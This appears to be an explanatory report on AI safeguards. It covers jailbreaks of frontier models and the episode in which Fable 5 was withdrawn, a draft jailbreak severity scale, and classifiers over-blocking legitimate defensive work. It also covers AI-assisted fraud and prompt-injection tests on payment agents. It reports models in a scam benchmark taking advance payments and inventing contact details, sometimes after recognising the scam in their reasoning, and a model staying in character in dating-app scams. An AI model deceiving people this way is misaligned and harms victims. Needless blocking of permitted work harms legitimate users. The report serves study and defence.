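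Fable 5 seems to have been harder to jailbreak. On June 9, the day Anthropic released it, AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, announced "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Within a few hours, his team could get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes let an agent take several malicious steps.

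The second result matters more for agents, because an intrusion takes many steps and an unreliable jailbreak may leave the agent stuck partway through. But two or three days of work wouldn't deter a well-funded attacker. The main obstacle might be keeping an account open that long while setting off the classifiers.

Three days after Davies reported progress toward a universal jailbreak, Anthropic said that no tester had found one. Both statements can be true, because Davies had not reported a finished jailbreak.

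Anthropic's own tests also suggest that Fable 5 was a large improvement. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get help with offensive tasks and could go back and try again whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, SC Media reported. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones.

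Anthropic also ran a public bug bounty, in which people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task, but no universal one. The attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so many must have been quick or automated. AISI's result is better evidence of what a few determined experts can do.

A separate test measured whether the classifiers detect an agent that is openly building exploits. Anthropic reports that they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Each run could last up to 300 turns, so the classifiers usually flagged it early, but an agent could still do some work before then.

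In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes this to training the model to refuse more reliably, so the figures mainly describe the model itself and not the classifiers around it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the jailbreaks or specify which other safeguards were on.

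OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages aren't comparable, because one counts refused requests and the other counts successful attacks over hundreds of turns. OpenAI says Astra's improvement also holds over longer tasks, citing its offline tests and jailbreak testing by its staff and outsiders.

Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1 are similar to those for Fable 5. Anthropic calls jailbreaking Fable 5.1 extremely difficult but not impossible. The classifiers got the highest rating for recognizing each category of harmful cyber request. The safeguards rely heavily on them, because without them the model cooperated with misuse, and accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards about equally strong.

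### How Fable 5 was withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. It had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

That week, researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to show how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic.

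On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the report during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

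At about 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable or Mythos. US export rules can treat a foreign national's access as an export even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

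The order didn't ban Americans from using Fable, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with the new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques.

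It isn't clear how much the classifier influenced the government's decision. Lutnick said only that his department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that Anthropic had also agreed to security commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

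### What is known and what is disputed

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something its safeguards were supposed to block, but they disagree about how dangerous that was and how Anthropic responded.

| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic, or sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak give access to? | The full cyber abilities of the stronger model | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
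| How did Anthropic respond to the warning? | It brushed off the concerns and wouldn't fix or withdraw the model | It got no details at first and never refused to fix anything |
| Was the order justified? | Yes, because Anthropic had been reckless | No, because no model could meet this standard |

The officials' version comes mainly from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined a request to fix or withdraw Fable. The two sides contradict each other about the phone calls, and outsiders have no recording or transcript to check their accounts against.

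Anthropic also gave the same problems to other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government could repeat the tests.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need and that the model had worked as intended. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that Fable could produce a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attacks.

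This evidence makes it unlikely that the jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos. But it doesn't rebut the government's best argument. An official told Axios that other models weren't a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. A gap in the safeguards could matter more on a stronger model because, even if the first people to find it got nothing unusual, someone else might get more out of it. Anthropic's tests compared what the Amazon researchers had obtained and couldn't cover everything a more determined attacker might have tried.

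That argument might have justified an urgent investigation, but it is harder to see why it justified a 90-minute deadline, especially if the government hadn't told Anthropic what the threat was. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because its legal basis was never designed for public AI systems.

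Anthropic objected to the order, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted this done through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The company argued that if every provider had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. AISI's record supports that argument, since it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

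### The security professionals' letter

On June 14 Stamos and other security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and soon had more than 100. The signers included Moussouris, the internet pioneer Paul Vixie, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos.

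The letter's signers argued that the jailbreak had only allowed secure code review, which they didn't consider an offensive ability. They also pointed out that several other models could do the same work, including one that anyone could download. According to SC Media, they described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

They thought the order would hurt defenders more than attackers, because a criminal could use another model while a company that followed the law would lose its best tool for repairing its software. Stamos added that Chinese models weren't far behind Fable at analyzing flaws.

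The signers know what defenders need, but many also work for companies that use or sell AI tools and would benefit from fewer restrictions. If Mythos-class models really weren't much better than others at these tasks, defenders wouldn't lose much by switching to another model for three weeks. The letter is more convincing about the precedent than about the immediate damage, because companies can't rely on a model they may suddenly lose access to.

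*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Moussouris had also warned that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier did block the technique, but with more false positives. Moussouris was right about the harm to defenders, even if the technique was easier to block than she expected.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

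Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, or even an agreed definition of the word. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

In July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four axes.

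| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
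| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The reviewers add up the scores and convert the total to one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

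In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have had a high capability gain, but one that did so today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model's output would be the same.

By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would also score at or near zero for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work. That score would have supported Anthropic's side of the dispute. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason for Anthropic not to be the only one scoring jailbreaks of its models.

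The scale still leaves a lot to judgment. Reviewers have to decide which tools attackers already have, which depends on the attacker. A teenager may not be able to use a professional tool that a state agency uses every day. Reviewers also have to decide how similar two results must be to count as the same. For example, a weaker model that finds a flaw after a hundred attempts hasn't quite matched a stronger one that finds it immediately.

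Adding the scores can also make very different jailbreaks look alike. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that helps only a little with a few tasks, but is well known and usable by anyone, might score 1, 1, 4 and 4. One that greatly helps experts with many kinds of attack, but is very hard to find and use, might score 4, 4, 1 and 1. Both add up to 10, although a state-backed group with plenty of time could do far more damage with the second.

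Anthropic's draft partly deals with this by letting reviewers raise the level, but not lower it, after adding the scores. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix was available, or if the jailbreak could be combined with others. This is a sensible precaution, but it means two careful reviewers could still reach different levels.

A jailbreak's score can also fall while the overall danger rises. If ten companies release models that can all find the same serious flaws, a jailbreak of any one model adds little to what attackers could do with the others, so its score falls. But victims are worse off than when only one model could find those flaws, because attackers have ten models to try. The scale can help a provider decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't measure the overall threat from AI.

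The draft also does not settle when a government should order a model offline. A government could reasonably want a model withdrawn at CJS-3, or only at CJS-4 and after a failed fix. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the highest severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. OpenAI has said it is working with other companies on a common rating system, which would make it easier to apply the same standard to everyone.

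The scale does make some of Anthropic's claims easier to interpret. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the scale's five levels, so this statement doesn't rule out a jailbreak at the High level.

### What honest users lose

When Fable's classifiers block secure coding, incident response or the analysis of existing malware, it is usually because of the safety margin.

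The blocks began before Fable. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April for help with a common programming tool's new configuration options. A safeguard blocked the request as a cyber violation. Helton applied to the Cyber Verification Program and got access a few days later, with a warning that it didn't cover ransomware. He reports that Opus 4.7 wrote ransomware for him anyway.

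This is one person's experience with an older model and an earlier version of the program, but it shows why the number of blocks is a poor measure of security. In Helton's case, the safeguards stopped a harmless request and then let through one that Anthropic specifically prohibits.

Delays are especially harmful during an attack. Suppose a hospital's security team finds a strange program on its network and asks an agent to analyze it. If a classifier blocks the request by mistake, the team can use a weaker model or work by hand, but it can't wait two days for a decision on Defense Access, so verified access mainly helps teams that applied before they needed it.

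Longer tasks are more likely to be blocked by mistake because each step is another chance for error, just as each repeated attack is another chance to get past a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping an agent at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of interruption is then about 1% for a 10-step task and about 63% for a 1,000-step task. A false positive rate that looks tiny for a chatbot could therefore make an agent very frustrating to use.

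Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave a warning about interrupted work that fits this pattern. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted and acknowledged that its limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### How often do safeguards block harmless work?

Refusal rates depend heavily on the requests. Most of the closed models in the CyberDualEval study refused more than a quarter of the safe requests, but those tasks were close to the line between defense and attack, so an ordinary programmer would presumably see far fewer refusals.

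Anthropic used more typical requests, taken from a sample of cyber-related sessions with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A language model picked out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The comparison is useful because all the models faced the same kind of work, but any mistakes the language model made about which sessions were defensive would affect the results.

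Blocking fewer requests isn't always an improvement. Sonnet 5 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1, but it also missed some requests to search compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic wanted to block. Outsiders therefore can't judge a safeguard unless the provider publishes both kinds of mistake, blocking legitimate work and missing prohibited requests.

The newest figure comes from early tests, in which Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Users should notice a change that large, but a relative drop doesn't show how common blocks are. It could mean going from 20% of someone's requests blocked to 9%, or from 2% to 0.9%. A penetration tester might start near 20% and a web designer well below 2%.

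### Is a wide safety margin worth the cost?

Anthropic mainly defends the wide margin by arguing that without it, the company would have had to limit Fable to selected partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

Suppose a programmer makes 100 requests and Fable's classifiers wrongly block 10 of them. Fable answers the other 90, and the blocked requests switch automatically to Opus 4.8, which answers them unless its own safeguards block them too. The blocks are annoying, but the programmer is still better off than if Anthropic had held Fable back and left Opus to answer all 100.

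This is a good argument for releasing a model with a wide margin instead of not releasing it, but it doesn't show that the margin has to be this wide. The argument is also weaker for agents, because one blocked step can hold up the other 99 in a 100-step task.

The value of a wider margin depends on what attackers could do with the extra requests it blocks. The classifier that Anthropic added in June probably had little direct benefit, because according to Anthropic, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Some of those models also had weaker safeguards. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware in a demonstration. Some capable models also run outside any provider's control.

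The classifier blocked additional requests from honest users, but it may still have been worth adding for them if it helped persuade the government to let Fable return.

A wide margin is easier to justify at launch, when nobody knows how attackers will use a model, than months later. Anthropic has narrowed some of its safeguards as it learned more. It says it changed Fable 5's biology classifiers so that they trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch. The cyber safeguards have also become less disruptive since July, despite the wider margin on Fable 5.1. If each new model starts with a wide margin, defenders will face the most blocks when the model is newest and could give them the biggest lead over attackers.

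## How are agents kept from committing fraud?

The safeguards that block hacking would miss many frauds, since Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware or another cyber element. Fraud needs its own safeguards because it can consist entirely of ordinary acts such as writing emails, opening accounts and paying bills. These acts become criminal when they involve a lie, which the agent often can't detect.

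### One refund request from two customers

Suppose a woman asks an agent to get her money back for a $240 coffee machine that never arrived. The agent finds the order in her email and submits the shop's refund form, stating that she didn't receive the parcel. A man sends the same agent the same request about the same model, but he did receive his machine, so his claim would be fraudulent.

The agent takes the same steps for both customers. Checking the courier's tracking page wouldn't help it tell them apart, because both parcels are marked as delivered. A thief took the woman's parcel from her doorstep after it arrived. If the agent refused every claim for a parcel marked as delivered, it would fail the people who most need help with a refund. A penetration tester's client can confirm that it ordered a test, but there may be no record of what happened to the woman's parcel.

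An agent is more likely to detect a fraud if the user needs it to invent something. If a shop asks for a police report and the user tells the agent to forge one, the conversation now contains the lie, and the model can refuse. Training a model to refuse is therefore more useful against frauds where the model has to make up the false part than against those where the user supplies it.

A shop might notice that a man has already claimed refunds for three lost parcels this year. But if he uses an AI agent to make 40 claims to 40 different shops, each shop sees only one. The AI provider could see all 40 if he uses a single account, but it would still need to rule out that the account belongs to an honest business claiming refunds for its customers.

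### What scammers have used models for

In many published cases, the model writes text and people carry out the rest of the fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as the police to demand fines. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and share purchases.

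Based on the scammers' own messages, OpenAI thinks they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, losses OpenAI couldn't verify. The account users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts, so some of the people running the scams may have been victims of trafficking.

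OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports on accounts that posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. The fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes it as unusual because it combined an automated chatbot with prompts that people typed by hand.

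In 2026, Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps that a Chinese app studio had built with Claude. The studio advertised the apps as fully human but used Claude to play most of the people on them. Anthropic found that in two weeks of April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Once users ran out of free messages, they had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting.

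The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media. This helped convince suspicious users that the app was genuine, and Claude couldn't do it. Anthropic therefore treats the case as evidence of both the capabilities and the limits of current models.

A scammer who uses a model to translate messages still has to read the replies and decide what to do next, which limits how many victims one person can handle. The dating studio had largely removed that limit by having a model run the conversations.

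Anthropic's August 2025 report describes an earlier version of the dating scheme, a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped scammers write messages to their targets. It also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. They used it to invent work histories, pass coding tests and do much of the work, and Anthropic concluded that they couldn't have done the jobs without it. OpenAI had reported similar hiring schemes in June 2025.

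The job scheme is especially hard to detect once someone has been hired, because the employer receives working code. A request to fix a bug looks the same whether it comes from a legitimate employee or someone using a false identity.

Criminals who supply other fraudsters have also used models. Anthropic found that a French-speaking member of the group behind several of the year's data thefts had used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment-card records.

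### What the rules prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits carrying out scams, phishing and other fraud, and writing content for them. It therefore applies to the dating studio and to a scammer who only wants a message translated. It also prohibits misrepresenting professional credentials and making, buying or selling false documents, including identity cards and financial or employment records. These rules would cover the North Korean workers' invented work histories.

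Like the malware rules, the fraud section has no exception for authorized security work. This is awkward for a company that hires testers to send fake phishing emails to its own staff, a practice the computer section would allow.

Anthropic separately prohibits using fake personas to convince people that they are talking to a human. Consumer chatbots and agents must disclose that they are AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. The disclosure rule is easier to enforce than a ban on fraud, because an investigator can check a dating app for a disclosure without showing that anyone lost money to a lie.

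Anthropic's help page also bans using agents to make unauthorized or fraudulent payments, or to run multiple accounts to get around a platform's safeguards. Someone who has an agent buy a television with a roommate's saved card, without permission, breaks the payment rule even if the shop is genuine and delivers the television. The agent may see only that the browser has a saved card, not that the user lacks permission to use it.

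### Will a model run a scam if someone asks?

Criminals have long had to pay people to talk to their victims, so a scam that earns little from each victim is worthwhile only if labor is cheap. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether AI models would do that work. In the scam, a seller offers free patio furniture online, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with another copy of the same model playing the buyer.

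Buyers paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. Running both sides of every conversation cost at most $18, about 2.5 cents per payment. The table shows how the 120 conversations with each model ended. "Agreed to payment on delivery" means the seller stayed in its role but let the buyer wait for the furniture before paying.

| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance | Buyer left, or no clear result |
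|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 92 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 12 | 89 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opus rarely refused, but it usually dropped the demand for advance payment, which protected the buyer just as well, so the refusal column understates how often it protected buyers. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Sonnet also dropped the demand, but mostly with buyers who were wary of sending money to strangers. They took payment from most of the more trusting buyers, who needed the protection more.

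The 61% figure doesn't predict how many real people would pay. Squire told the buyers to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met certain conditions, and also told them they were in a simulation. The conversations involved no real accounts or money. The results are better evidence of what the sellers were willing to do.

The sellers' instructions never used the word "scam". They told the model to get money for delivery and to discourage buyers from collecting the furniture themselves. An honest seller who offered delivery could give similar instructions, so a model that followed them wasn't necessarily choosing to steal. In one conversation, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement looked legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture and no way to deliver it.

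The most suspicious buyers wanted evidence that the seller was a real person they could find, and several models acting as sellers made it up. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. Trained refusals should be most useful in cases like these, where the model makes up the lie itself.

Recognizing the scam helped, but didn't always stop it. Squire found signs of recognition in 472 conversations, usually in the seller's private reasoning, and the buyer still paid in advance in 133 of them. A provider that can read this reasoning could stop the conversation even if the model would continue. Anthropic found similar evidence in the dating apps. In a few of the exchanges it sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who had mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character in its replies.

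*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), an older benchmark, found even less resistance. It had groups of agents carry out financial fraud on a simulated social network, from posting phishing content to asking for money transfers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at 0.3%. The two tests are too different to show whether models have improved. The older one also found that more capable models generally committed fraud more successfully. If that still holds, safeguards will have to improve as models do to keep the risk from rising.

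OpenAI runs its own tests of whether a model acts safely when someone asks an agent to do something harmful. The tests use examples from real conversations and score the model's actions as well as its final answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra recognized harmful requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and took fewer harmful actions. It gives fraud as one example of where Astra improved. Because the examples are deliberately difficult, the results are more useful for comparing the two models than for estimating how often an agent helps a fraudster.

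### Confirming a payment

An agent can also make a bad payment for an honest user, by mistake or because someone tricked it. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy that specifies when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The table shows how often each model made an unauthorized transaction.

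| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorized transactions but just over a third of Astra's, because Astra made far fewer without it. With the policy, Astra was only slightly better than Terra. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates should be much lower in ordinary use.

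Like other approval settings, a confirmation step doesn't prevent fraud if the fraudster is the one confirming. The man with the coffee machine would approve his own refund claim, and someone with a stolen password would approve the login.

Confirmation is more useful when the fraudster is an outsider. An agent that handles a company's email might receive a fake invoice, or a message that appears to come from a supplier and gives a new account number. OpenAI tested how malicious emails affect its "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and can read email and use connected apps. In 100 test runs, it sent them 16,600 emails designed to make them divert payments, forward mail or reveal private information, and none succeeded.

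Gray Swan, a security company, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in material it read, and some of these attacks aimed at unauthorized payments. OpenAI reports that when attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI also acknowledges that human testers found ways to manipulate dots, though these usually took considerable preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

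### Looking across accounts

Fraudsters often need many accounts, so AI providers and other websites try to make accounts harder to create. Anthropic prohibits automated sign-ups to its service and the use of multiple accounts to avoid detection. Many websites use captchas, which are puzzles that are supposed to be easier for people than for software. These websites can't rely on Anthropic's cyber classifiers to stop an agent from solving a captcha, because Anthropic lists captcha solving as outside the classifiers' scope.

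Sign-up limits do little to stop a well-funded organization. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, had accessed Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts and conversations. This was essential in the dating case because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. The studio told Claude never to admit that it was automated, but a legitimate companion app might also want its characters to stay in role after telling users that they are AI. Thousands of personas going through the same stages of conversation in the same order would be much stronger evidence of a scam.

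Even a provider that looks across all its own accounts sees only part of a fraud. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, where scammers had been contacting their targets. The dating studio used other companies' models to edit photos and suggest replies, so Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, and with Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. Sharing is especially useful against fraud because the victim is often the one who notices it, and may report it to a bank or a messaging app without knowing that the scammer used AI.

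### Proving that a customer approved a purchase

A shop that receives an order from an agent wants to know whose agent it is and whether the customer agreed to the purchase. Payment companies and Google have introduced systems to help shops check both.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, approved agents use a secret key to add a digital signature to their requests. The shop checks the signature against a matching public key to confirm that the request came from an approved agent. Each signature is valid only briefly and for one website, so a thief can't copy it and use it at another shop. The protocol could help a shop like Amazon recognize shopping agents, but only those that choose to identify themselves, and the shop can still turn them away.

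Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the customer's card number. Only that agent can use the token, and only as the customer has permitted. A stolen token is therefore less useful to a thief than a stolen card number, which might work at thousands of shops.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the customer's approval in digitally signed statements called mandates. A customer who is present can sign for a specific basket of goods and its price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later can sign limits in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $150 each. If the agent buys four tickets, or pays $300 for one, the bank can compare the purchase with what the customer signed.

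Signed approval is most useful when a customer claims never to have ordered something. It makes a false claim harder to pass off as true, and it protects a customer whose agent exceeded its instructions. But it can't show that the right person gave the approval if a thief has taken over the customer's phone and can unlock it.

The approval also doesn't show that the seller is honest. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested agents built on six models against 363 scam websites. 186 sites fooled none of the models, and 13 fooled all six. The hardest fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of the successful deceptions. The agents could read nearly all of the warning signs, but they were better at noticing that a site looked untrustworthy than at explaining how it would take the user's money, which they needed to understand before deciding whether to pay.

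If an agent pays one of these websites within its user's limits, the mandate is a valid record of a payment to a criminal. The same would be true of Squire's furniture scam if a real buyer signed a mandate for the delivery fee. The record could make it harder for victims to get their money back if a bank treats their approval as proof that the payment was legitimate.

A mandate wouldn't settle the two refund claims either. Both customers bought a coffee machine, so both would have a valid signature, and their agents could identify themselves honestly when asking for the money. The shop could learn more by requiring customers to give the courier a code before receiving a parcel. The man would find it hard to claim that nothing came after giving his code, and the courier wouldn't have left the woman's parcel on the doorstep for a thief to take.

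## What happens after misuse is found, and where can a banned user go?

A provider usually closes an account after confirming that its user has misused an agent. A determined attacker may need only a few days to get another, so much of the value of an investigation comes from what the provider learns before the ban and whom it tells afterwards.

### From a flag to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing and, where they can, identify who is responsible. They then ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve Anthropic's safeguards, and share their findings with governments and other companies when relevant.

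One of the best-documented examples involves biology, but the procedure is the same for hacking. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers working at a military institute, so investigators looked into who had sent the request. They traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. That month, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks relaying its traffic, and told other AI companies and government authorities.

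Besides the cases that classifiers flag, investigators find others by looking for unusual spikes in an account's activity, comparing that activity with public reports of attacks and watching hacker forums. Outsiders also send tips. A tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation.

After a flag, Anthropic can warn the user or limit the account instead of banning it. If it suspects something like unauthorized resale, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail this check. It can also narrow a verified security team's access without removing it.

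Anthropic's published cases don't usually state how long misuse lasted before the ban, but some give a rough idea. An attacker used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and the lone hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days after detection mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Banning one account immediately can alert attackers before investigators have found their other accounts. But another attacker took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so even a ban on the first day could come too late.

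### What a provider does with the evidence

Investigators use each case to improve the safeguards. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that Anthropic was expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques that high-risk attackers used most. The company was also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many stages of an attack on their own, a behavior that the standard catalogue of attack techniques doesn't cover.

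Cases also show where safeguards failed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and phishing pages, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development.

Critics faulted Anthropic in 2025 for publishing no indicators of compromise, and its September 2026 report included them for several cases. These indicators can reveal a break-in that a company missed, but they are less useful for preventing the next attack because attackers can move to new servers. OpenAI also shared indicators with partners after banning the Korean-language accounts that had worked on malware.

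It is harder to find out what the police do with this information. Anthropic publishes a count of its reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, 15,079 in the first half of 2026, but its transparency page has no similar count for hacking or fraud. In individual cases, Anthropic often says that it informed the authorities, but we can't tell from that whether anyone was arrested.

### Appeals and wrongful bans

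Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many accounts were banned for hacking or fraud.

About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the overturned bans were less than 0.4% of all bans. The first figure is probably higher than the rate of wrongful bans, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The second is probably too low, because some honest users give up without appealing. Fraudsters who run thousands of disposable accounts also add to the number of bans without adding many appeals.

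Even so, the 42,000 reversals in six months affected a lot of people. A wrongful ban can be especially harmful to a business that relies on agents, since all of them may stop at once.

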